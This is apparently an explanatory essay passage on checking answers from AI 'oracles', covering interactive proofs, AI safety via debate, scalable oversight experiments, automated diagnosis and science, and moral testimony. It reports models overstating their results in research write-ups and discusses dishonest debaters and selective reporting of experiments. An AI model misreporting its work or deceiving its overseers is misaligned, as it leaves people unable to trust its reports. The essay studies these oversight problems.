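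FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, uses a simpler check. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, and a program compares the model's answer with the known one. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the hardest tier, where the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. The people who set the problems already understand the solutions, so these scores measure ability well. They don't show whether the model's reasoning was sound, and the method can't check answers to questions nobody has solved.

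### Testing an answer with random questions

A verifier can sometimes test an answer without any proof. Suppose an oracle multiplies two grids of numbers, or matrices:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     claimed product C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |                         | 43  51 |
```

The last entry should be 50. To test *C* without redoing the multiplication, the verifier tosses coins to make a list *r* of 0s and 1s. It then multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares that with *C* times *r*.

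| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

A wrong product of any size fails for at least half the possible lists. Take one wrong entry, and the coin toss that decides whether its column counts. Changing that toss changes the mismatch in the entry's row by the size of the error, so the row can't match both ways. Each round therefore misses an error with probability at most ½, and 20 rounds miss it with probability at most

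2<sup>−20</sup> = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million.

Testing takes much less work than multiplying when the matrices are big. With 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes 10<sup>12</sup> small multiplications, while 20 rounds of testing take 6 × 10<sup>9</sup>, about 170 times fewer. The oracle must commit to *C* before it has access to the coin tosses. If it could predict that the verifier would always use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column and still pass.

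In an interactive proof, the verifier also asks follow-up questions. Suppose an oracle claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for all four combinations of true and false, when it is true for only three. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when "*x* or *y*" is true and 0 when it isn't. The oracle is therefore claiming that the formula's four values add up to 4, when they add up to 3.

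1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of *y*, as a formula in *x*. The honest reply is *x* + 1, but adding its values at 0 and 1 gives only 3. To defend 4, the oracle has to send something false, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 10. The false formula gives 21 and the true one 11. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so almost any random number leaves the oracle with another false total to defend.
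3. The verifier asks for the formula in *y* when *x* is 10. The honest reply is 10 − 9*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To reach 21, the oracle might send 10 + *y*.
4. The verifier picks 7 for *y* and works out the original formula itself: 10 + 7 − 70 = −53. The oracle's formula gives 17, which exposes the lie.

Here it would have been quicker to count the four combinations. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, but the conversation needs only 100 rounds. (Real versions do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers short.)

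In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved which questions such conversations can answer. A verifier with limited time and random coin tosses can learn from an untrusted prover the answer to exactly those questions that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. "Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE. These questions include which player can force a win in many board games, even though there may be astronomically many positions. They do not include undecidable questions.

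The theorem assumes that the prover can't predict the coin tosses, that the verifier calculates without mistakes and that the question has an exact mathematical form. The question of whether a drug is worth its side effects has no such form. The theorem also allows the prover unlimited computing power, but a real oracle may know the right answer and still be unable to work out the replies that would convince the verifier.

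### Two oracles and a judge

Debate is meant to provide some of the same benefit for questions without formal proofs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers in short turns, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying will be harder than exposing a lie, so that the best strategy is to tell the truth.

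Suppose a system analyzes patient records in 1,024 steps and concludes that a drug lowers mortality. A judge has no time to read the whole analysis. The opposing system says the mistake is in the second half, then in the first half of that half, and so on. After ten halvings a single step remains, perhaps the assumption that patients who took the drug were no healthier beforehand than the others. The judge checks it by looking up how many patients in each group were frail. As in the interactive proof, the debate reduces a large false claim to smaller ones until the verifier can check one directly.

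Irving and his co-authors showed that a judge who can check only simple things could settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters were perfect. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns revealing pixels to support their answers. Cheating was difficult because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them.

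The halving works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments whose flaw neither side can locate. A dishonest debater offers a chain of 100 plausible steps, knowing that the conclusion is false but not which step fails. The honest debater may also know that the conclusion is false but can't tell the judge which step is wrong. The judge can then end up accepting false conclusions by letting such arguments stand, or rejecting true ones by dismissing every long argument that someone calls suspicious.

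In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) gave the two systems different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives a probability for each, and the prover then has to pick one and argue that its probability is too high or too low. The estimator can therefore admit that it doesn't know where the flaw is. If it gives each of the 100 steps 99%, and treats them as independent, the whole chain has a probability of

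0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%,

and a prover that can't find the flaw either has trouble showing that any particular 99% is wrong.

They proved that under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The important condition is stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The chain of 100 steps fails this condition, since raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise that of the conclusion from 37% to 90%. A conclusion supported by most of ten separate trials would pass, because small changes in each trial's credibility hardly affect it. Long mathematical proofs are also fragile chains, but people can check those with Lean. It isn't clear how many important questions outside mathematics have stable arguments.

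### What happened when people judged debates

Most experiments have created a gap in knowledge artificially, by letting the debaters read a long story that the judge can't. The judge then has to choose between two answers to a question about the story. Debate is often compared with "consultancy", where the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used people in every role. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters, which could support their arguments with quotations that a program had checked against the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of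 the time, up from 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, which is encouraging because developers can't avoid making their systems more persuasive as the systems improve.

The verified quotations probably matter a great deal because, as with the pixels, a debater can select them but can't invent them. For many real questions, the judge has no evidence this reliable.

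In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned its answer at random. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, where the debaters' only advantage was better reasoning, results against the judge alone were mixed. These mixed results are more worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise an oracle, because an oracle's advantage would be largely better reasoning.

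People also bring opinions to real questions. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate between two AI advisers made them about 10 percentage points more accurate overall than a single adviser did. The gain was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, so debate helped least where prior opinion was most often wrong. (On moral questions, the experimenters would have no agreed answers to score against.)

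The debaters in all these experiments were far weaker than the leading systems of December 2026, and the experimenters already knew the answers to the questions. Before relying on debate, a user can test it the same way on past questions from the same field, counting how often the judge is right. The user should also count how often the oracle is right without debate. If the oracle is right 95% of the time and the judge 88%, letting the judge overrule the oracle whenever they disagree will make the answers worse. Debate would still be useful for finding answers that deserve a closer look.

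## Answering scientific questions that need experiments

Measurement usually settles arguments about the physical world. When the oracle was asked whether a drug lowers mortality, its records fitted two explanations equally well: the drug might halve the risk of death, or doctors might have given it mostly to healthier patients. Better reasoning can't determine which is right. A perfect reasoner multiplies its odds on the two explanations by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one to its probability under the other. Here the records are equally probable under both, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

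A trial that assigns the drug by coin toss can change the odds, because the two explanations predict different death rates: 10% with the drug and 20% without it, or 15% in both groups. Suppose 10 out of 100 patients die with the drug, and 20 out of 100 die without it. The odds in favour of the first explanation are then multiplied by

(0.10/0.15)<sup>10</sup> × (0.90/0.85)<sup>90</sup> × (0.20/0.15)<sup>20</sup> × (0.80/0.85)<sup>80</sup> ≈ 7.3.

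With 300 patients in each group and the same death rates, the factor would be about 400. An oracle could calculate this before anyone took part, and advise people on how large a trial they need. But it couldn't work out how many patients would die. If it isn't allowed to act, it has to ask people to run the trial or remain uncertain.

### Choosing the next test

Advice about which experiment to run can save a lot of work. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest effective dose of a drug out of 1,024 evenly spaced doses. They know that the highest dose works, and that every dose above an effective one works too. As in Gwern's example of the exam's pass mark, they can find the answer in ten tests by always testing the middle of the remaining range.

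If the laboratory instead picks doses at random, about 170 candidates remain on average after ten tests. To be certain of the answer, it has to test both the lowest dose that works and the dose just below it. That takes about 683 tests on average if it never repeats a dose, and 1,536 if it can repeat doses.

Gwern counted this saving as an argument for agents, but it comes from choosing the doses well, and whoever chooses them doesn't have to run the tests. An oracle can name a dose, wait for a technician to report the result, and then name the next.

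Waiting for each result has a cost as well. If a test takes a month, the laboratory has to trade tests against time.

| Plan | Tests | Months |
|---|---|---|
| One dose at a time | 10 | 10 |
| Two rounds of 31 doses | 62 | 2 |
| Every uncertain dose at once | 1,023 | 1 |

In the two-round plan, the first 31 doses divide the range into 32 blocks of 32, and the next 31 locate the answer within the block that contains it.

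Real tests can also give wrong results. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. Testing each dose five times and taking the majority result raises it to about 92%, but takes 50 tests. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedical science, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

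### Diagnosis by asking and testing

A doctor with a puzzling patient has a similar problem, but with thousands of possible diseases instead of doses. Most medical AI avoids this problem by taking in all the symptoms, scans and laboratory results at once, according to Daily Maverick's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has to decide what information to seek. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced new results for the system on October 22, 2026, alongside a paper in *Science*.

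Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version of the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. Each starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The person or AI making the diagnosis can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If someone orders a test that isn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. It originally replied "Not Available", but that revealed which tests didn't lead toward the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

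MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's model o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols confirmed this. The total cost was $795.

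The panel helped o3, already a strong model, mainly by reducing wasteful testing. Over all the cases in 2025, it cut the average cost of testing from $7,850 to $4,735, but raised accuracy only from 78.6% to 81.9%. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the newer study also attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models, with the panel adding to it.

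In that study MAI-DxO got 83% of the very hard cases right. Physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists who worked alone. In practice, a generalist would refer many of the hard cases to a specialist or a team, and the study included neither. The result is strong evidence that the system diagnoses simulated cases better than a single generalist does, but it doesn't show that the system would diagnose them better than a hospital.

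The simulations also leave out much of what makes testing difficult. In them, a biopsy result arrives at once, without pain or risk. Made-up results fit the rest of the case, while real results may be wrong or contradict each other.

None of the hard cases involved a healthy person, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. This error rate matters a lot for rare diseases. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease and a system wrongly reports it in 2% of the others, it will produce about 20 false alarms for each real case. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they don't show whether using the system would make patients healthier. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

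MAI-DxO could remain an oracle in a hospital, since it only needs to choose which tests to request. A nurse would still draw the blood, and people could refuse any test.

### What 950 agents found in a DNA database

Anthropic divided the work between machines and people differently. It formed a biology research group in the spring of 2026, built its own laboratory, and in September reported a first result in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, first attracted attention as an unusual repeating sequence in bacterial DNA, and Anthropic's researchers hoped to find similar oddities.

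About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20 for further study (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*, 2026). One agent spotted a series of DNA repeats "by eye" (Constantin, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, 2026). The repeats belong to a system found in viruses that infect bacteria.

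Anthropic describes the discovery as autonomous, with only high-level direction from its scientists. But Torres (2026) points out in *No. 027*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, that human scientists did all the biochemical work. They have not yet worked out what the system does.

The announcement annoyed some biologists. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that the enzyme was already known and that the new part was a pattern of repeats around it. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. This is a fair objection to the comparison with CRISPR. So far the discovery resembles CRISPR only in its pattern of repeats, whereas CRISPR became important because people learned what it does and how to use it.

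Narrowing 3,500 candidates to 20 may still be valuable. If each test took a scientist two weeks, testing all 3,500 would take about 135 years, while testing 20 would take 40 weeks. A database can show that repeats lie next to an enzyme's gene, but scientists need experiments to find out what the enzyme and the repeats do together.

### When the machine can run every experiment

AI systems can struggle to answer questions that need experiments even when they don't have to wait for slow laboratories. In research on AI itself, the experiments are programs, so a system can run all of them without anyone's help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved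 2%.

The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a worse fault in an oracle than failing to find a method. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent methods themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach, though they were also best placed to notice a weak answer.

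These failures contrast with AI's success in mathematics, and one likely reason is that feedback there is faster and clearer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof checker can report an error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation for a new battery material takes hours and gives only an indirect measure of its stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and people then have to interpret the result. Even a quick experiment may not show whether the idea or the test was at fault.

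Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, and found that the models' ideas converged. They attribute this partly to training on human preferences, which favours familiar answers. Someone who consults several oracles may therefore get less variety than they expect, and agreement between the oracles is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

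Another cause is that the scientific literature leaves out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge that laboratory workers pick up. Recording failures can help a great deal. In a 2016 study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a program that had learned from unpublished failed attempts beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

### Who should run the experiment

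A person, a robot laboratory that follows instructions, or the AI system itself, with control of the equipment, could run the experiments. Suppose the goal is to find the lowest effective dose by testing cells in a dish, and each test takes four hours.

- A technician who completes two tests per working day needs five days.
- A robot that works through the night and gets each dose straight from the AI needs 40 hours.
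- The same robot needs about ten days if a person must approve every test and checks the queue once a day.

With daily approval, the robot is slower than the technician. It is better for a person to approve a list of experiments in advance, covering any of the 1,024 doses of this compound on these cells. The robot then takes 40 hours again, and the AI can't order anything else. This applies the low-bandwidth oracle's short list to experiments. It works well for known materials but badly for a search for new compounds, because nobody can judge a compound safe before knowing what it does.

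A technician is slower than a robot but may notice a contaminated dish or an unreliable batch of chemicals that the instructions don't mention. A robot will miss such problems unless somebody has given it a sensor for them, though it can record every failed run. Giving the AI control of the equipment removes the most delay, but it also lets the system order materials and change things in the laboratory as well as write answers, which brings the risks of any agent.

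It also puts the choice of test, the test itself and the report in the same hands. Suppose a system tries 20 useless compounds, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

A report on that compound alone would be accurate about the test but badly misleading. People need a log of all 20 tests, kept where the system can't edit it. Bisht and colleagues recommend recording AI-generated hypotheses in a central repository before anyone tests them. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose the experiments while an AI links each result to the hypothesis behind it.

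For most laboratory questions, it makes sense for the AI to propose tests, a person to approve a range of them, and a technician or robot to carry them out. But the AI can reasonably run computer experiments itself if it works in an isolated workspace with a spending limit and someone else checks the conclusions.

### How a wrong answer comes to light

A second, independent experiment is the main way to expose a false scientific answer. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 compounds, of which 20 work. A test detects 80% of the ones that work and wrongly passes 5% of the others. On average, 16 good compounds and 49 useless ones pass, so only about a quarter of the apparent successes are real. If another laboratory repeats the test on those 65, about 13 good ones and two or three useless ones pass again, so about 84% of the remaining successes are real. If the second laboratory shares a fault with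 the first, such as a contaminated ingredient, the same false results may appear twice.

Before asking a question, it helps to decide what would show an answer to be wrong. Torres describes 12 "Millennium Problems for biology", published in September 2026. The organisers included a problem only if a standard laboratory could check the answer within days to weeks. This rule makes errors quick to find, but it excludes questions such as whether a drug improves survival over five years.

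An AI may also explain away a result that should have changed its conclusion. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for years before it won him a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed it. Nobody can test that claim, but they also cite a 2025 study in which language models doing simulated research consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. A user can test for this by adding a surprising but genuine result to the data and checking whether the oracle revises its answer.

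False rejections are the hardest errors to find, because people rarely test candidates that an oracle has rejected. A laboratory that received 20 candidates out of 3,500 could also test a random sample of the 3,480 rejects. If it tested 50 and found none worthwhile, nearly 6% of the rejects, or about 200, could still be worthwhile.

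## Judging answers to philosophical questions

An experiment can show how a pig reacts to an injury, and a survey of farms can show how many pigs live in crates, but neither can show whether it is wrong to eat pork. Someone who asks an oracle this question may want a fact, a way to make their own views consistent, or a decision.

Moral realists think there are moral facts, so eating animals could be wrong even if every person and machine approved of it. If they are right, an oracle can be mistaken about whether eating animals is wrong, just as it can be mistaken about whether a drug works, but nobody can run a trial to check the moral answer.

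Other people mainly want to know whether their views fit together. Philosophers often test a general principle against judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less secure. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes the aim as "reflective equilibrium", a state in which the principles and the judgements agree. Suppose someone believes all of the following:

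1. It is wrong to buy a product if making it causes serious suffering and it brings only minor pleasure.
2. Factory farming causes pigs serious suffering.
3. Bacon brings only minor pleasure.
4. It is not wrong to buy factory-farmed bacon.

An oracle can prove that these four beliefs can't all be true, and it can supply evidence about the second. But logic doesn't determine which one to give up, and two careful people might choose differently.

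An oracle could predict which lunch menu would bring the fewest complaints for a school that has to choose one by Monday, but the school would still have to decide how much complaints matter.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, doubts that philosophical questions always have one correct answer. If people ask whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, their existing moral concepts may extend to that case in several ways. They may still care which way an AI chooses, because they want it to reason as they would on reflection.

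### What philosophers answer

Developers often train a model on expert answers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes a 2020 survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. The table gives some of the results from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some gave other replies.

| Question | Share who accepted or leaned toward each answer |
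|---|---|
| May people ordinarily eat animals? | Yes 48%; only products such as milk and eggs 26%; neither 18% |
| Are there moral facts? | Realism 62%; anti-realism 26% |
| What matters most in ethics? | Character (virtue ethics) 37%; duties (deontology) 32%; results (consequentialism) 31% |
| Are some fish conscious? | Yes 65%; no 15% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%; yes 18% |

Between 40% and 45% of the philosophers who answered favoured the view that eating animals is ordinarily wrong, so the two sides are close. A model that learned to predict these answers would do best by reproducing the percentages. It would then forecast philosophers' opinions well, but a user who asked whether eating animals is wrong would learn only that experts disagree.

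The developers could instead train the model to give the most popular answer to each question, but this can produce a combination of answers that nobody holds. Imagine three philosophers who agree that suffering is the only possible objection to eating fish.

| | Can fish suffer? | If they can, is eating them wrong? | Is eating fish wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First philosopher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
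| Second philosopher | Yes | No | No |
| Third philosopher | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each philosopher is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another.

Experts' behaviour may also differ from their stated views. Leiter Reports (2012), a philosophy blog, quotes research in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists called themselves vegetarian considerably more often than other philosophers did. But the ethicists reported eating meat at their last evening meal at about the same rate as the others. They may have failed to live up to their beliefs, or held them less firmly than they said. Either way, a model would learn different things from their meals and from their answers.

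### Recording who said what

LawZero's Scientist AI is supposed to avoid just copying the spread of opinion. It would record each philosopher's view as a claim by that person, treat "eating animals is wrong" as a hidden variable, and estimate the probability that it is true. In the vitamin C example, trials measured the effect, and evidence from other topics showed how reliable health websites were. No trial measures whether eating animals is wrong, so the predictor has no comparable way to learn how reliable philosophers are about it.

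Suppose the predictor starts at even odds and reads the views of 100 philosophers, of whom 48 say eating animals is permissible and 45 say it is wrong. If it treats them as independent and each as 60% likely to be right, the odds that eating animals is permissible become

(0.6 / 0.4)<sup>48 − 45</sup> = 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1.

A machine might start with even odds that a philosophical claim is true, then learn that three philosophers endorse it. If it assumes that each philosopher is independently right 90% of the time, the odds rise to 729 to 1. If it assumes they do no better than a coin toss, the odds stay even. Collecting more opinions wouldn't show which assumption is right, because philosophers may agree only because they read the same books.

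*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also requires that every statement the system judges be either true or false. About 11% of the philosophers who answered a more detailed survey question favoured expressivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes. On a simple version of that view, saying "eating animals is wrong" is more like booing than reporting a fact, so it makes no sense to give the statement a 70% probability of being true. The predictor could still estimate how many philosophers will oppose eating meat in 2040, or whether a particular user would give it up after a month of reading both sides. These are factual questions, but the user may not have meant to ask either of them.

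### Wei Dai on philosophical competence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, argues that people don't understand what makes philosophical reasoning correct, so they can't tell whether a machine has learned it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as in a sense the opposite of mathematics, because a proof can end a mathematical dispute, but a philosophical one may continue no matter how many arguments and replies people exchange.

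Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may change its printed answer a finite number of times and never signals that it has finished. Such a machine could handle the halting problem by printing "runs forever", running the program, and changing the answer to "halts" if the program stopped. Its final answer would always be right, but a reader who saw "runs forever" could not tell whether it was final. In the same way, philosophers might eventually reach the right view about animals without anyone being able to tell that they had.

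The obvious way to build a machine philosopher is to train it on what human philosophers have written. Dai divides their reasoning into three parts:

- They propose new ideas and arguments.
- They evaluate the ideas and arguments they already have.
- They change how they do both, in response to what they have considered so far.

A model might learn to evaluate arguments fairly well. But it would have few examples of important new ideas to learn from, and philosophers mostly don't record how their way of thinking changes. Developers could have a model search for the arguments that a trained evaluator scores highest, but the search might find arguments that score well because of the evaluator's mistakes.

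A commenter suggested comparing several models with human reasoning that was not in their training data, and gaining confidence if the models kept agreeing as they improved. Dai replied that the models might fail on whole classes of problems nobody had thought to test. For example, a test written before anyone worried about insect welfare would not show how a model reasons about insect farms.

Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators did badly at the time. Anyone can see that a hand with six fingers is wrong, and developers can take as many photographs of real hands as they need. Mistakes in philosophy are harder to spot, and developers can't produce good examples of it as easily. Image generators have since become much better at hands, which fits the argument.

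Training a model to follow human wishes may make its answers to philosophical questions less trustworthy. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that a competent philosopher should currently be unsure what values are, and therefore unsure whether serving human wishes is right. Training that punishes such doubts could distort the model's reasoning about ethics or teach it to hide its doubts. A commenter replied that developers could have one system research philosophy, with no sense of itself as an agent, and have others carry out instructions. That division would suit an oracle, though the commenter wasn't certain it would remove the conflict.

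### Progress without agreement

Philosophers often make progress by ruling out positions, even when they can't agree on a replacement, which makes Dai's argument less discouraging. One example challenges the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a clock stopped at 7:30 last night, and a woman with no reason to distrust it looks at it at 7:30 this morning. Her belief about the time is true and justified, yet it seems odd to say that she knows the time. In the survey, only 24% of respondents to a question about knowledge favoured the justified-true-belief account, while 32% favoured some other analysis and 31% thought there was none.

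A counterexample like the stopped clock would be a useful answer from an oracle, and readers could judge it for themselves without first agreeing on a theory of knowledge.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson goes further and holds that philosophy is a science, no more different from the other sciences than they are from each other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that, if so, machines able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right. In the comments, Dai asked why people have imperfect but useful formal theories of mathematical proof and scientific inference, but nothing remotely similar for philosophy.

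Others are more hopeful. Clay and Ontiveros expect AI to speed up philosophical progress significantly, perhaps as much as writing did. According to Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), a number of academic philosophers already use AI in their research, which displeases some colleagues. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog says AI can reasonably likely do good philosophy, but accepts that its answers generally can't be verified. A critic of Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) suggested that machines might have more room to improve at philosophy than at technology, because humans are only just capable of philosophy. Dai thought companies would spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it.

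Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of philosophy eventually, and thinks the main difficulty is getting it to reason in ways people would endorse. He suggests that much of philosophy may be logic, attention to the facts, and the kind of clear thinking that is useful elsewhere. If so, developers can train a model on the parts people can check. In an argument about eating fish, for example, logicians can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and biologists can check the assumptions about fish nerves. Vegans and farmers can each say whether the model has stated their case fairly. Nobody has an answer key for the remaining step, weighing a fish's suffering against a person's pleasure.

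Skill at the checkable parts might carry over to that step, but evidence from other fields gives some reason for doubt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is that expert reviewers rejected AI agents' research papers. In philosophy, the gap may be hard even to measure. Reviewers can agree that an AI research paper has failed, but philosophers judging an argument about eating meat might split according to what they already believed. Debate between AI systems doesn't remove this problem, since a judge still has to decide which side was right.

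### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be enough to accept an oracle's moral answers, even if people knew that the oracle got moral questions right. They call this the problem of moral testimony, which means someone else's word on a moral question.

Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is trustworthy and reliable, so Eleanor believes her. Few people would object if Eleanor had asked whether a mushroom was poisonous, but many feel that something is missing when she settles a moral question this way.

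Hills accepts that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding is a set of abilities, including explaining the reason in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Eleanor can't work out from her friend's verdict whether she may eat oysters, wear leather or finish a steak that someone is about to throw away. And if she stops eating meat, she won't be doing so for the reasons that make it wrong. Hills therefore thinks people have strong reasons to seek understanding instead of relying on moral testimony, even when the testimony is reliable.

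Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people ask for moral advice all the time, often because they care about acting well and suspect that they are biased. For example, someone who loves bacon may be a poor judge of whether to give it up, so asking a less biased friend could be a sign of good character.

David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) focuses on the risk of wronging others. Suppose Eleanor's own judgement on such questions is right 60% of the time and her friend's is right 80% of the time. By deferring, Eleanor cuts her chance of a mistake from 40% to 20%. If she relies on her own judgement instead, she puts others at greater risk of being wronged for the sake of her own understanding. This is a strong reply when she has to act soon. It is also compatible with Hills's view that understanding is valuable, because Eleanor can defer now and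 ask for the reasons later.

But it is unclear where the 80% would come from. Sarah McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, points out that people can check a weather forecaster's record by looking outside, but have no similarly independent way to check a moral adviser's. If Eleanor judges her friend's record by her own moral views, she will rate the friend highly when they agree, which is least helpful when her own views are in doubt.

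Writers on AI ethics have proposed machines that would leave more of the thinking to the user. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu describe a system that gathers facts and applies the user's moral standards to them more consistently than the user could. Eleanor might tell it that she cares most about suffering and learn which foods cause the least. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that the user of such a system would still be too passive. Their assistant would ask questions, supply facts and point out faulty reasoning, but leave the conclusion to the user. This would meet much of Hills's concern, but it would be less useful to someone who reasons badly even with help or has to decide quickly.

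Extensive use of AI might also weaken the skills that understanding requires. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) warns that overreliance on chatbots erodes people's skills, and objects to using chatbots as proxies for moral judgement.

### Rated as better

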